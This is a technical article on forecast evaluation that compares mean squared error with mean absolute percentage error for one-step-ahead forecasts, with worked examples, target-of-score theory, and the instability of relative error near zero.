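# Squared error and relative error as scores for one-step-ahead forecasts

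## One-step-ahead forecasts and the two scores

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales or the hourly load on a power grid. A forecasting model uses past values of the series, sometimes with other data, to predict a future value. A one-step-ahead forecast is a prediction of the next value, made from the data up to the present. It suits decisions that recur every period. For example, a shopkeeper who reorders each evening knows today's sales and needs a forecast of tomorrow's.

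The usual way to compare two models for one-step-ahead forecasting is to have both forecast the same periods and average a score over them. A score is a rule that turns a forecast and the actual value observed later into a number, with lower numbers for better forecasts. Mean squared prediction error averages the squares of the errors. Mean relative prediction error, which businesses call mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), averages the absolute errors as fractions of the actual values. On the same forecasts, the two scores can favor different models by a wide margin.

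### Producing the forecasts

An analyst has a series of 120 monthly values and holds back the last 20. She fits the model to months 1 to 100, forecasts month 101, and records the error. She then adds the actual value for month 101 to the known data, forecasts month 102, and continues in this way through month 120. This produces 20 forecasts, each using only data up to the month before.

The last known data point is called the forecast origin, and the procedure is called rolling-origin evaluation because the origin moves forward with each forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) lists time series cross-validation and prequential evaluation as other names for much the same procedure. The alternative is a fixed origin, where the analyst forecasts all 20 months from month 100. Each series then gives only one one-step-ahead forecast. The other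 nineteen are for later months, and forecasting further ahead is a different problem, since short-term movements may dominate the next value while trend and season may matter most 400 steps ahead. With a fixed origin, the result also depends on what happened in that one period, such as a Christmas season.

A model's parameters are the numbers estimated by fitting it to data, such as the 0.9 in "next month will be 0.9 times this month". When the value for month 101 arrives, the analyst can keep the 0.9 and apply it to the new value, or refit the model and perhaps get 0.88. Users of classical methods such as exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values with most weight on the recent ones, usually refit at every step. Users of machine-learning models mostly feed in the new values and retrain only occasionally, since a series with a new value every five minutes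 leaves no time to retrain at each step. Both approaches are legitimate, but an analyst who refits one model every month and freezes the other is comparing refitting schedules as well as models, and should say so. An analyst who refits can keep all the past data, which suits short series, or drop the oldest value whenever a new one arrives.

Forecasters hold data back because a flexible enough model can reproduce its training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore distinguishes residuals, which come from the training data, from forecast errors, which come from the test data. A comparison should use only forecast errors. The course notes *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeat a list by the statistician Chris Chatfield of unfair ways to "improve" forecasts. A crude one is to fit the model to all the data, including the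 test set. An easier mistake to make is to try several models on the test set, keep whichever did best, and then present its forecasts of that test set as if the set had not been used to choose the model.

A rolling origin makes such leaks easier, because test values pass into the training data one step later by design. Hewamalage and colleagues describe analysts who smooth or normalise a whole series before splitting it, which puts information from the test period into the training data. They also describe a "one-day-ahead" model that uses summary statistics of the full day. The model can't run until midnight, so staff who work from nine to five get the forecast after the day it covers has begun.

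Akaike's information criterion can be used to choose a model without a test set. It measures how well a model fits its training data, with a penalty for the number of parameters. In large samples, choosing the model with the lowest value amounts to choosing the one with the lowest mean squared error of one-step-ahead forecasts. However, the criterion cannot compare models of different families, and it does not help in choosing a model by relative error. Comparing exponential smoothing with a neural network therefore requires held-out forecasts.

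A graph of one-step-ahead forecasts is no substitute for a score. The naive forecast, which repeats the last value, looks excellent on such a graph because its line is the series shifted one period later. Readers notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines, but the error is the vertical gap.

### The scores

Write yₜ for the actual value in period t, xₜ for the forecast of it made one period earlier, and n for the number of forecasts. Σ stands for the sum over all of them. Mean squared prediction error (MSPE) is

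MSPE = (1/n) Σ (yₜ − xₜ)²

An error of 10 adds a hundred times as much to this sum as an error of 1. The result is in squared units, such as squared dollars, so many people report its square root, usually abbreviated RMSE, which is in the same unit as the series. The similar abbreviation RMSPE generally means something else, discussed below.

Neither MSPE nor its root means much to a reader who does not know the size of the series. The textbook chapter *Error measures* makes the point with the average absolute error, the plain distance |yₜ − xₜ|: an average miss of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 and poor for one that sells 30. Relative error removes the unit by dividing each miss by the actual value, |yₜ − xₜ| / |yₜ|, and mean relative prediction error (MRPE) is the average:

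MRPE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − xₜ| / |yₜ|

Multiplying this by 100 gives the MAPE. The MAPE is scale-free, so switching from dollars to cents does not change it. However, it is undefined if any yₜ is zero, and periods with small actual values weigh heavily in it.

One can also square the relative error before averaging:

mean squared relative error = (1/n) Σ ((yₜ − xₜ) / yₜ)²

The square root of this quantity is the root mean square percentage error (RMSPE), which the organisers of the Rossmann Store Sales forecasting competition used as their measure. It divides each error by the actual value, as relative error does, and then squares the result, as squared error does.

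### Four periods and two models

Suppose a series takes the values 100, 80, 20 and 1, and two models forecast each value one step ahead.

| Period | Actual value | A's forecast | A's squared error | A's relative error | B's forecast | B's squared error | B's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 96 | 16 | 4% | 88 | 144 | 12% |
| 2 | 80 | 83 | 9 | 3.75% | 72 | 64 | 10% |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 4 | 10% | 17 | 9 | 15% |
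| 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 300% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Mean | | | 9.5 | 79% | | 54.3 | 22% |

Model A has a much lower MSPE, 9.5 against 54.3, but a much higher MRPE, 79% against 22%. Period 4 causes the reversal. Model A misses by 3 units in both period 2 and period 4, so the squared error is 9 each time, but the relative error is eighty times larger in period 4, where the actual value is 1. Period 4 accounts for 94% of A's total relative error. Without it, A does better on both scores, with an MRPE of 5.9% against 12.3%.

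Squared error also depends heavily on one period, the first. Two thirds of B's total comes from that period, where the actual value was largest and B missed by 12. Squaring the relative error makes the dependence on period 4 worse. A's mean squared relative error is 2.25, about thirty times B's 0.07, and almost all of A's comes from the last forecast.

If relative errors keep their signs when averaged, forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low, and a poor model can look nearly perfect. Model B is too low by 12%, 10% and 15% and then too high by 50%, so its signed average is only −3.25%, though every forecast missed by at least 10%. *Error measures* gives an example with plain errors, in which demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 misses by 1 every time but has an average error of zero. A forecast that follows the alternation but is always half a unit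 too low has an average error of half a unit, even though it is closer in every period. Signed averages measure bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low, so they are worth reporting beside a score but cannot replace one.

### Two other things called relative error

The literature also uses "relative error" for other formulas. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) defines it as the error divided by the forecast, and uses "absolute percentage error" for the version divided by the actual value. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) defines a relative error as one model's error divided by the error of a benchmark, usually the naive forecast, in the same period. Hewamalage and colleagues use the same definition.

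The choice of denominator changes how the models compare. Dividing by the actual value puts B far ahead. Dividing by the forecast reduces model A's last error from 300% to 75%, since A forecast 4, and the averages become 23% for A and 19% for B, so B is only slightly ahead. Dividing by the naive forecast's error puts A ahead again. Over periods 2 to 4, where a previous value exists to repeat, A's errors average 0.11 of the naive forecast's and B's average 0.16.

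Practitioners also disagree about the denominator. Green and Tashman (2009) asked forecasters what it should be. SAS's *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)* (2010) reports that 56% chose the actual value, 15% the forecast, and 29% something else, such as the average of the two. These shares are rough, because the survey was an informal poll of a discussion list and a magazine's subscribers. Even so, with this much disagreement it is unwise to compare two companies' percentage errors before seeing both formulas.

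### Who uses which score

Older evidence suggests that academics have mostly preferred squared error, while businesses have mostly preferred percentage errors. Gneiting surveyed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that summarised forecasting performance with an average score, 177 used squared error in some form, 51 used absolute error and 17 used absolute percentage error, with some papers using several. Percentage errors were more common in the two specialist forecasting journals, where 13 of 57 papers used them, and rare in the meteorology journals.

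Gneiting also collected four surveys of businesses and organisations, in which the percentages are shares of respondents:

| Year of survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

The jump after 1982 is striking, though four separate surveys are not enough to establish a clear trend. Gneiting guesses that percentages are popular because businesses forecast demand, sales and costs, none of which go below zero.

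These figures are old, and newer ones are patchier. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, by Blue Yonder, a software vendor that wants MAPE retired, cites a 2018 Gartner survey that found MAPE the most popular measure in sales and operations planning. Weller and Crone (2012), in *Supply Chain Forecasting*, surveyed 200 manufacturers and asked for forecast error only as MAPE. The 103 that answered for single products one month ahead gave an average of 40%, though Weller and Crone suspected that some had reported their accuracy instead of their error.

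In *An Overview of Performance Measurement for Demand Forecasting*, Robus, Kőműves and Walter counted the measures used in 193 papers from 2013 to 2022 that forecast demand with neural networks. MAPE was the most common, with 92 of 343 recorded uses, or 27%. Root mean squared error accounted for 23% and mean squared error for 15%, so the two forms of squared error together were more common than MAPE, even in a field close to business.

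Recent machine-learning papers on general benchmarks rely even less on percentage errors. *TimeRecipe* (2025) uses squared and absolute error for its long-range and traffic data, and scale-free measures for the M4 competition data, whose series differ vastly in size. *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) uses squared and absolute error as its main measures and MAPE as an extra. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which tests Google's pretrained forecasting model TimesFM-3 against classical methods, reports MAPE in a supplement, along with a count of the series for which it can't be computed. These include every series of one of the paper's eight simulated kinds. None of the three papers relies on MAPE for its main result, though three is a small sample and all of them forecast several steps ahead.

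### One number from many possible ones

Models A and B each gave a single number per period, but there is usually a range of possible outcomes. A forecaster might think that next month's sales have a 30% chance of being 10, a 40% chance of being 20 and a 30% chance of being 60. These probabilities are the forecaster's predictive distribution. Its mean weights each value by its probability, which gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 29. Its median is the middle value, with no more than half the probability on either side, which here is 20. The mean and median are equal when a distribution is symmetric and differ when one tail is long, as it is for much sales data. People who ask for a forecast seldom specify whether they want the mean or the median. Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams on forecasters who are asked for their "best prediction" with no definition of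 "best". The choice of score defines "best", whether or not anyone intended it to. Over many such months, a forecast of 29 would have the lowest mean squared error, while a forecast of 10 would have the lowest mean relative error.

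## What forecast each score rewards

Suppose a shopkeeper expects sales next month of 10, 20 or 60, with chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. Before the month begins, she can work out how any forecast will score on average. The table gives these averages for four forecasts. Each is the best of the four under one of the scores, although all four rest on the same beliefs about sales.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected relative error | Expected squared relative error |
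|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 429 | 18.6 | 90.5% | 1.24 |
| 20 | 510 | 15.0 | 50.0% | 0.43 |
| 13.5 | 669 | 17.6 | 46.8% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 790 | 19.0 | 45.0% | 0.31 |

A score's target is the feature of the predictive distribution that gives the best expected score. For squared error it is the mean, 29, and for absolute error the median, 20. Gneiting calls a score consistent for a feature if a forecaster who reports that feature can never expect to do better by reporting something else, whatever her distribution. The term comes from Murphy and Daan, who in 1985 imagined forecasters working to a "directive", such as to forecast the expected value, and wanted the evaluation to use a measure that matched it. A forecaster told to report the mean could fairly object to being scored by relative error, because her 29 ranks last of the four forecasts under that score.

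### Squared error and the mean

Write Y for the unknown next value, m for its mean and x for the forecast. E stands for the average over all possible values of Y, weighted by their probabilities. The error x − Y is the sum of two parts, x − m and m − Y, and squaring it gives

(x − Y)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − Y) + (m − Y)²

Now average over Y. The first term does not involve Y, so it stays as it is. The middle term vanishes because m − Y averages zero. The last becomes the variance of Y, which leaves

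E(x − Y)² = variance + (x − m)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, which is 429 in the shopkeeper's case. She controls only the second term, which is zero when she forecasts the mean. A forecast of 20 is 9 below the mean, so it adds 81, for a total of 510. A forecast of 38 is 9 above the mean and also adds 81.

### Relative error as reweighted absolute error

The median minimizes expected absolute error. Suppose the shopkeeper raises her forecast from 10 to 11. Her error grows by 1 if sales turn out to be 10 and shrinks by 1 if they turn out to be 20 or 60. The two larger values have a combined probability of 70%, so the change lowers her expected error by 0.4. Raising the forecast keeps lowering her expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above it, which is true until she reaches the median.

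Relative error is absolute error multiplied by 1/y. Raising the forecast by one unit still helps with the higher outcomes and hurts with the lower ones, but each outcome now counts in proportion to its probability divided by its size:

- sales of 10 count 0.3/10 = 0.030, or 55% of the total
- sales of 20 count 0.4/20 = 0.020, or 36%
- sales of 60 count 0.3/60 = 0.005, or 9%

More than half the weight is at 10, so raising the forecast above 10 increases the expected relative error, even though there is a 70% chance that sales will exceed 10. By the same reasoning, the best forecast under relative error for a continuous quantity with density f(y) is the median of the distribution with density proportional to f(y)/y. Gneiting calls this the median of order −1.

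*A Collection of Scoring Functions for Assessing Point Forecasts* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024), a software package manual, gives the conditions for this result. The values must be positive, Y must have a finite mean, and the area under f(y)/y must be finite. The last condition fails if too much probability lies close to zero, in which case every positive forecast has an infinite expected relative error.

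De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*, prove that a best forecast under relative error always exists, but show that it may not be unique. If Y is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, every forecast from 1 to 2 has an expected relative error of 40%. They break the tie by taking the midpoint, 1.5. They also show that fitting a model to minimize MRPE is equivalent to minimizing absolute error with each training observation weighted by 1/y, so an analyst can use existing software for absolute error.

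### The theorem on weighted scores

Relative error is one case of a general result that Gneiting proves. If we multiply any score with a known target by a weight that depends only on the actual value, the new score's target is the same feature of a different distribution. That distribution is the original with each probability multiplied by the weight, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

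An expected weighted score is a sum of terms, each a probability times a weight times a score, so attaching the weight to the probability instead of the score leaves the sum unchanged. Rescaling the weighted probabilities to sum to one multiplies every forecast's expected score by the same constant, so it doesn't change which forecast is best.

The theorem does not cover weights that depend on the forecast. Gneiting finds that dividing the absolute error by the forecast moves the target in the opposite direction, to the median of a distribution with density proportional to y·f(y), which is 60 for the shopkeeper. If two companies had her product and her beliefs and both reported a "percentage error", the one that divided by actual sales would reward a forecast of 10, and the one that divided by the forecast would reward a forecast of 60.

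Squared relative error is squared error with a weight of 1/y², so its target is the mean of the reweighted distribution:

E[Y × 1/Y²] / E[1/Y²] = E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²]

Park and Stefanski (1998), in *Relative-error prediction*, derived this formula before the general theorem existed, and illustrated their methods by predicting counties' gasoline sales from their populations. In the shopkeeper's case it gives 0.055/0.00408, or about 13.5. Jones, Park and colleagues (2008), in *Relative error prediction via kernel regression smoothers*, state the condition that both averages must be finite. They also split the expected score much as one splits expected squared error. With g for the target,

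E((Y − x)/Y)² = 1 − (E[1/Y])²/E[1/Y²] + E[1/Y²] × (x − g)²

The first two terms add up to the lowest score any forecast can achieve, which is 0.26 here, and the last term is the extra error from forecasting a value other than g. Weighting by 1/y² shifts probability towards small values, so g is below the mean unless Y is certain. The RMSPE is the square root of this score, so g minimizes it too.

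### The lognormal case

The lognormal distribution is a common model for positive quantities with a long upper tail. Y is lognormal if its logarithm is normal, with mean μ and variance s². Its median is exp(μ), and its mean is higher, at exp(μ + s²/2), because of the upper tail.

The theorem is easy to apply to lognormal distributions, because multiplying a lognormal density by a power of y gives another lognormal. A weight of 1/y lowers μ by s² and leaves s unchanged, so the target of relative error is exp(μ − s²). A weight of 1/y² lowers μ by 2s², which gives a distribution with mean exp(μ − 2s² + s²/2) = exp(μ − 3s²/2). The last three columns give the targets when the median is 100.

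| Score | Target | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | exp(μ + s²/2) | 100.5 | 113 | 165 |
| Absolute error | exp(μ) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relative error | exp(μ − s²) | 99.0 | 78 | 37 |
| Squared relative error | exp(μ − 3s²/2) | 98.5 | 69 | 22 |

At s = 0.5, about two thirds of actual values fall between 61 and 165. At s = 1, the range is 37 to 272. A forecaster who minimises MRPE at s = 1 forecasts 37, so the actual value will exceed her forecast 84% of the time.

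The true mean and median both do badly on relative error at s = 1. The mean, 165, has an expected relative error of 197%, and the median 113%. A forecast of zero always has a relative error of exactly 100%. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a flat forecast of zero can win on MAPE, and here it beats a forecaster who knows the exact distribution and reports its mean or median. The effect is milder at s = 0.5, where the expected relative error is 50% for the mean, 43% for the median and 38% for the relative-error target.

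In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) plots a lognormal series with the mean at about 4.5, the median at about 2.5 and the MRPE-optimal forecast at about 1. He describes the MRPE-optimal forecast as close to the mode, the most likely value. It equals the mode for the lognormal, but this is a peculiarity of that distribution, and the mode is a poor guide to the MRPE-optimal forecast for others.

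Rostami-Tabar is mainly concerned with models that are fitted with one score and evaluated with another. A model fitted by squared error learns to forecast the mean, which is then penalized under MRPE. If the model supplies a whole predictive distribution, the simple remedy is to report a different number for each score. At s = 0.5, the forecast to report for MRPE is 22% below the median.

### Why low forecasts do well on relative error

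Relative error favors low forecasts. If sales can't be negative, a forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of the actual value, and only a forecast of zero misses by that much. A forecast that is too high can miss by any percentage. Forecasting 10 when 40 sell is an error of 75%, while forecasting 40 when 10 sell is an error of 300%, though both miss by 30 units. Someone who thinks sales of 10 and 40 are equally likely therefore minimizes their expected relative error by forecasting 10.

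MAPE favors low forecasts even when demand has no long upper tail, though such a tail strengthens the effect. SAS's *tumbling dice* (2011) describes an experiment by Kolassa and Martin in which each roll of a fair die stands for a day's demand, so demand is symmetric around 3.5. According to *Error measures*, a constant forecast of 3.5 has an expected MAPE of 71%. Raising the forecast to 4 worsens the score to 81%, while lowering it to 3 improves it to 61%. The best forecast is 2, which scores 52%, compared with 59% for a forecast of 1. A shop that stocked 2 units a day would run short on four days out of six.

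SAS concludes that forecasters judged only on MAPE will deliberately forecast low, causing chronic shortages. McKenzie (2011), in *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting*, makes a similar argument about economic forecasters. McKenzie establishes the incentive theoretically but doesn't show how many forecasters respond to it.

The bias can also arise unintentionally. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, Tofallis finds that choosing among methods by MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low. An analyst who tries a dozen models and keeps the one with the lowest MRPE may therefore end up with one that forecasts too low. She can test for this by lowering all of a model's forecasts by 10% and scoring them again. If the model was unbiased and the change improves its MRPE, the score is rewarding bias on her data.

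### Forecasts that do not add up

Businesses often need forecasts of parts and of a total, such as sales in each shop and in the whole region, and usually require the forecasts for the parts to sum to the forecast for the total. The means of the parts always sum to the mean of the total, but Kolassa points out in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) that MRPE-optimal forecasts do not always add up in this way.

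Kolassa's example has two series, which could be the sales of two shops in thousands of units. Each follows the same gamma distribution, another model with a long upper tail, and has a mean of 2. The best forecast of the total depends on whether the shops' sales are independent or tend to move together (a correlation of about 0.78) or in opposite directions (about −0.66).

| Score | Best forecast for one shop | Sum for two shops | Best for total, independent | Best for total, moving together | Best for total, moving oppositely |
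|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Absolute error | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| Relative error | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.56 |

If the shops' sales are independent, a good month in one partly offsets a bad month in the other. The total therefore varies less, relative to its size, than either shop's sales, and the downward pull on its forecast is weaker. The best forecast of the total is 2.67, almost twice the 1.39 obtained by adding the best forecasts for the shops. A warehouse that ordered 1.39 would have about a third of the 4 that customers buy on average.

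MRPE-optimal forecasts do not add up for real sales. Kolassa writes that they never add up, but they would if one shop always sold exactly twice as much as the other. A retailer therefore has to choose between minimal MRPE and forecasts that add up. Kolassa compares wanting both to insisting that 95% quantiles add up. The stock that covers a region's demand 95% of the time is almost always smaller than the sum of the stocks that would do the same for each shop, and few people with statistical training would expect the two to be equal.

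Absolute error has the same problem in a milder form, except when the distributions are symmetric. Among the common scores, only squared error and its variants, such as RMSE and weighted sums of squared errors, are safe for forecasts that must add up.

### The case for relative error

Some users do care about the size of an error relative to the actual value. De Myttenaere and colleagues mention finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and product prices, where customers sometimes react more to relative changes than to absolute ones. Tofallis adds that relative accuracy matters most when the scatter in the data grows with the values. If a miss of 5 on a value of 100 and a miss of 50 on a value of 1,000 are equally good forecasts, an average of squared errors will mostly measure performance on the large values.

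These are good reasons to divide by size, and dividing by the actual value does make errors on large and small products comparable, as such users want. But it also gives a single product's low outcomes more weight than its high ones, which pulls the best-scoring forecast downward. Dividing instead by a number known when the forecast is made, such as the product's average sales over the past year, makes products comparable without this pull, because every possible outcome for a product gets the same weight.

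The financial example supports dividing by a value known when the forecast is made. An investor calculates her return by dividing her gain by the price she paid, which she knows today, not by tomorrow's price. Customers who react to a price rise also compare the new price with the old one.

Relative error is harder to justify in stock control. A shop that orders 40 units and sells 10 has 30 left over, and one that orders 10 when customers want 40 loses 30 sales. Relative error treats the first mistake as four times as bad as the second. With 20 and 40 in place of 10 and 40, it treats over-ordering as only twice as bad. A fishmonger might agree that leftovers are worse than lost sales, but the cost of an unsold fish does not depend on how many others were sold, so it gives no reason for the ratio to change.

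Dividing the error by the actual value is right when the loss itself has that form. For example, if a surveyor's fee falls by the percentage by which her valuation misses the eventual sale price, the low forecast is the correct one for her. Few people who report a MAPE have such a contract in mind. Wanting a score that doesn't depend on the unit of measurement is not a sufficient reason either, because Gneiting lists such a score for positive quantities, y/x − log(y/x) − 1, that is consistent for the mean.

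Giving equal percentage errors equal weight may be the wrong aim. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares MAPE with a loss function that gives a percentage error more weight in a larger area. In the baseline scenario, the prediction for every area is off by 2%. In the second scenario, errors are smaller everywhere except in the smallest area, and MAPE rises to 2.5% while the other loss falls from 11.08 to 2.9. In the third, most errors are smaller than in the baseline but the largest area's error is much larger, so MAPE falls slightly to 1.97% while the other loss rises to 18.19. The two measures therefore rank the three scenarios in opposite orders. The scenarios are invented, so they don't show how often this happens, but an official who allocates money by population would have reason to prefer the second scenario to the third.

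### When the choice hardly matters

Gneiting cites a 1969 result by Granger that applies when the predictive distribution is symmetric with a single peak. Any score that depends only on the size of the error, and grows with it, then rewards forecasting the mean, which equals the median. Squared and absolute error therefore reward the same forecast for such a distribution. Granger's result does not cover relative error, which also depends on the actual value, and the die example shows that symmetry alone does not make relative error reward the mean.

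For relative error, the distribution must also be narrow and far from zero. If it is roughly normal, the target is below the mean by a fraction about equal to the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. With a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, the target is about 4% below the mean. At 10% the gap is about 1%, and at 5% it is about 0.25%, which is too small to affect most decisions.

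The gap between the two targets depends on how uncertain the next value is given everything known today, not on how much the series varies over time. Electricity load may double between night and evening, but if an operator's distribution for the next hour has a standard deviation of 2%, the two targets differ by about 0.04%. One-step-ahead forecasts often have narrow distributions, so MRPE distorts them less than it would distort forecasts for a distant period.

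The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including root mean squared error and MAPE. Gneiting objects that this gave its staff an impossible task, since no estimate can minimise both. That is correct in principle, but by the same calculation, the best estimates under the two measures would have been almost the same for a county whose population the staff knew to within a few percent.

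*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical comparison in which the average ranking of forecasting methods differed only slightly between the common measures. The choice of measure may therefore matter little to someone choosing one method for a large and varied collection of series. It may matter more to a shop with a few slow-selling products, because an average rank over many series can hide large differences on the skewed ones.

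## Why relative error becomes unstable near zero

Relative error also works poorly for slow-selling products, because they sell almost nothing in some periods. A miss of 2 is 2% of an actual value of 100, 200% of an actual value of 1 and 20,000% of an actual value of 0.01. The squared error is 4 in all three cases. If a model misses by 2 in each of a hundred periods with actual values of 100, its MRPE is 2%. One more miss of 2, in a period with an actual value of 0.01, raises its MRPE to 200%.

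Relative error becomes unstable when the actual value is close to zero and the model could not have predicted that it would be. When a small value is predictable, the forecast can still be close in proportion. For example, a solar farm predictably produces very little just after sunrise, and a forecast of 0.011 for an actual value of 0.01 is only 10% off.

When the actual value is positive and below both models' forecasts, the lower forecast has the smaller relative error. The two relative errors differ by the gap between the forecasts divided by the actual value. For forecasts of 3 and 4, the relative errors are 50 percentage points apart if the actual value is 2, and 10,000 points apart if it is 0.01. One or two periods with actual values near zero can therefore decide a comparison of two models.

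### Why more data may not help

An average usually stabilizes as it includes more forecasts, but average relative error may not. Suppose the actual values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and a model always forecasts the mean, 0.5. Its other scores are ordinary, with an average absolute error of 0.25 and an MSPE of 0.083.

Suppose the actual values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the forecast is always 0.5. For any k of at least 1, the relative error exceeds k when the actual value is below 0.5/(k + 1), which happens with probability 0.5/(k + 1). The relative error therefore exceeds 9, or 900%, in 5% of periods, 99 in 0.5% and 999 in 0.05%. Errors ten times as large are about ten times as rare, so each tenfold range, such as 9 to 99 or 99 to 999, adds about 1.1 to the expected relative error. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the expected relative error is infinite.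 The same happens with any positive forecast when the density of the actual values is positive at zero, because the chance that the relative error exceeds k then falls only roughly in proportion to 1/k.

One way to watch the infinity build up is to ignore all actual values below some cut-off δ and then lower the cut-off. The expected relative error of the forecast 0.5 is then

½ ln(1/δ) − ln 2 + δ

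and its expected squared relative error is close to 1/(4δ) when δ is small.

| Cut-off δ | Expected relative error of 0.5 | Expected squared relative error of 0.5 | Best constant forecast under relative error | Expected relative error of the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 21 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 2,490 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 6.2 | 250,000 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

Collecting more data has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off. Rivin proves in *Spheres and Minima* that the smallest of n independent values averages about 1/(f(0)(n + 1)), where f(0) is the density at zero. Here f(0) is 1, so the smallest of 100 values is typically around 0.01 and the smallest of 10,000 around 0.0001. An analyst who scores 10,000 forecasts instead of 100 should therefore expect a much higher MRPE, even with the same model and the same kind of data. The MRPE grows with the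 logarithm of the number of forecasts, and the mean squared relative error grows roughly in proportion to that number.

Random variation in the MRPE does not average out with more forecasts either. If the smallest of n values is 1/n, its relative error is about n/2, which adds about 0.5 to the MRPE whatever n is. With a hundred forecasts or a million, the smallest value is below 1/(10n) in about one evaluation in ten, and that single period then adds at least about 5, or 500 percentage points, to the MRPE.

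The table's last two columns show how a forecaster would respond. As the cut-off falls, the best constant forecast drops towards zero and its score approaches 100%, the score a zero forecast gets in every period.

### Conditions for a finite mean and variance

De Myttenaere and colleagues give the exact condition for the expected relative error to be finite. They divide the values of the outcome Y between 0 and 1 into slices, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on. In the slice from 1/(k + 1) to 1/k, 1/Y lies between k and k + 1, so the slice adds about k times its probability to the average of 1/Y. The expected relative error is finite for every forecast if the outcome has zero probability of being exactly 0, these contributions have a finite sum, and the same holds for the matching slices below zero. Otherwise, the expected relative error is infinite for every forecast except zero.

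They consider two cases for positive values. In the first, the probability that Y is at most ε is ε, as in the uniform example. The slices then contribute 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. In the second, the probability is ε², so very small values are much rarer. The k-th slice contributes (2k + 1)/(k(k + 1)²), which shrinks like 2/k², so the sum is finite.

A formula in *Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments* (2026) extends this to other powers. For positive Y and q,

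E[1/Y^q] = q ∫ P(Y ≤ t) / t^(q+1) dt

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The part above t = 1 is always finite, so only the behavior near zero matters. If P(Y ≤ t) behaves like t to the power a there, the integral is finite when a is greater than q and infinite otherwise. The mean of the relative error involves 1/Y, so it requires a above 1. The variance involves 1/Y² and requires a above 2. De Myttenaere and colleagues' second case, with a equal to 2, therefore has a finite mean but an infinite variance.

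When a score has a finite mean but infinite variance, its average settles eventually, but slowly and with sudden jumps. Infinite variance also undermines the usual tests of whether one model is better than another. Franses (2015) points out in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* that several common scores lack the moments those tests require. Squared relative error needs larger values of a, above 2 for a finite mean and above 4 for a finite variance.

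Some familiar distributions fail these conditions. The exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, has *a* = 1, so its expected relative error is infinite. The gamma distribution in Kolassa's example of two shops has *a* = 2. Its relative-error forecasts for a single shop are well defined, but the average relative error would be erratic in a simulation of that shop's sales. The lognormal distribution meets the conditions for every power, because its probability near zero falls faster than any power of *t*.

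An infinite expected relative error does not always matter in practice. A normal distribution has some density at zero however far away its mean is, so its expected relative error is infinite for every forecast except zero. But when the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, only about one value in 7 million is closer to zero than 1% of the mean, and no practical evaluation will include one. When the standard deviation is half the mean, about one value in 460 is that close to zero, and a forecast of the mean has a relative error of at least 9,900% on each of them. The approximation for the relative-error target of a narrow normal distribution is safe to use because the values it ignores do not occur in practice.

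Real measurements usually have a smallest possible nonzero value, such as one unit or one cent, which keeps the mean relative error finite. If no actual value is below c, a relative error can't exceed the miss divided by c, but this limit is high when the miss is much larger than c. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) recommends relative error for quantities that are positive by design and stay far from zero, such as the prices of expensive goods. A forecast of a house price might miss by $50,000, but houses seldom sell for as little as $500.

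### The forecast of zero

When every other constant forecast has an infinite mean relative error, zero is the best constant because its error is 100%, even though it uses no information about the series. A model whose forecasts vary may do better if it predicts the small values well, as the solar farm's operator does. But if the operator's predictive distribution for the next value has positive density at zero, her best forecast for that period under relative error is also zero.

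This is a stronger version of the pull towards low forecasts. The best forecast still depends on the data when the mean relative error is finite, but when it is infinite, the best forecast is zero whether the mean of the series is 0.5 or 5 million.

### Exact zeros

If the actual value is exactly zero, any nonzero forecast has an infinite relative error, and a single such period makes the MRPE infinite. If the forecast is also zero, the relative error is 0/0, which is undefined. De Myttenaere and colleagues set 0/0 to 1, so a perfect forecast of zero counts as a 100% error.

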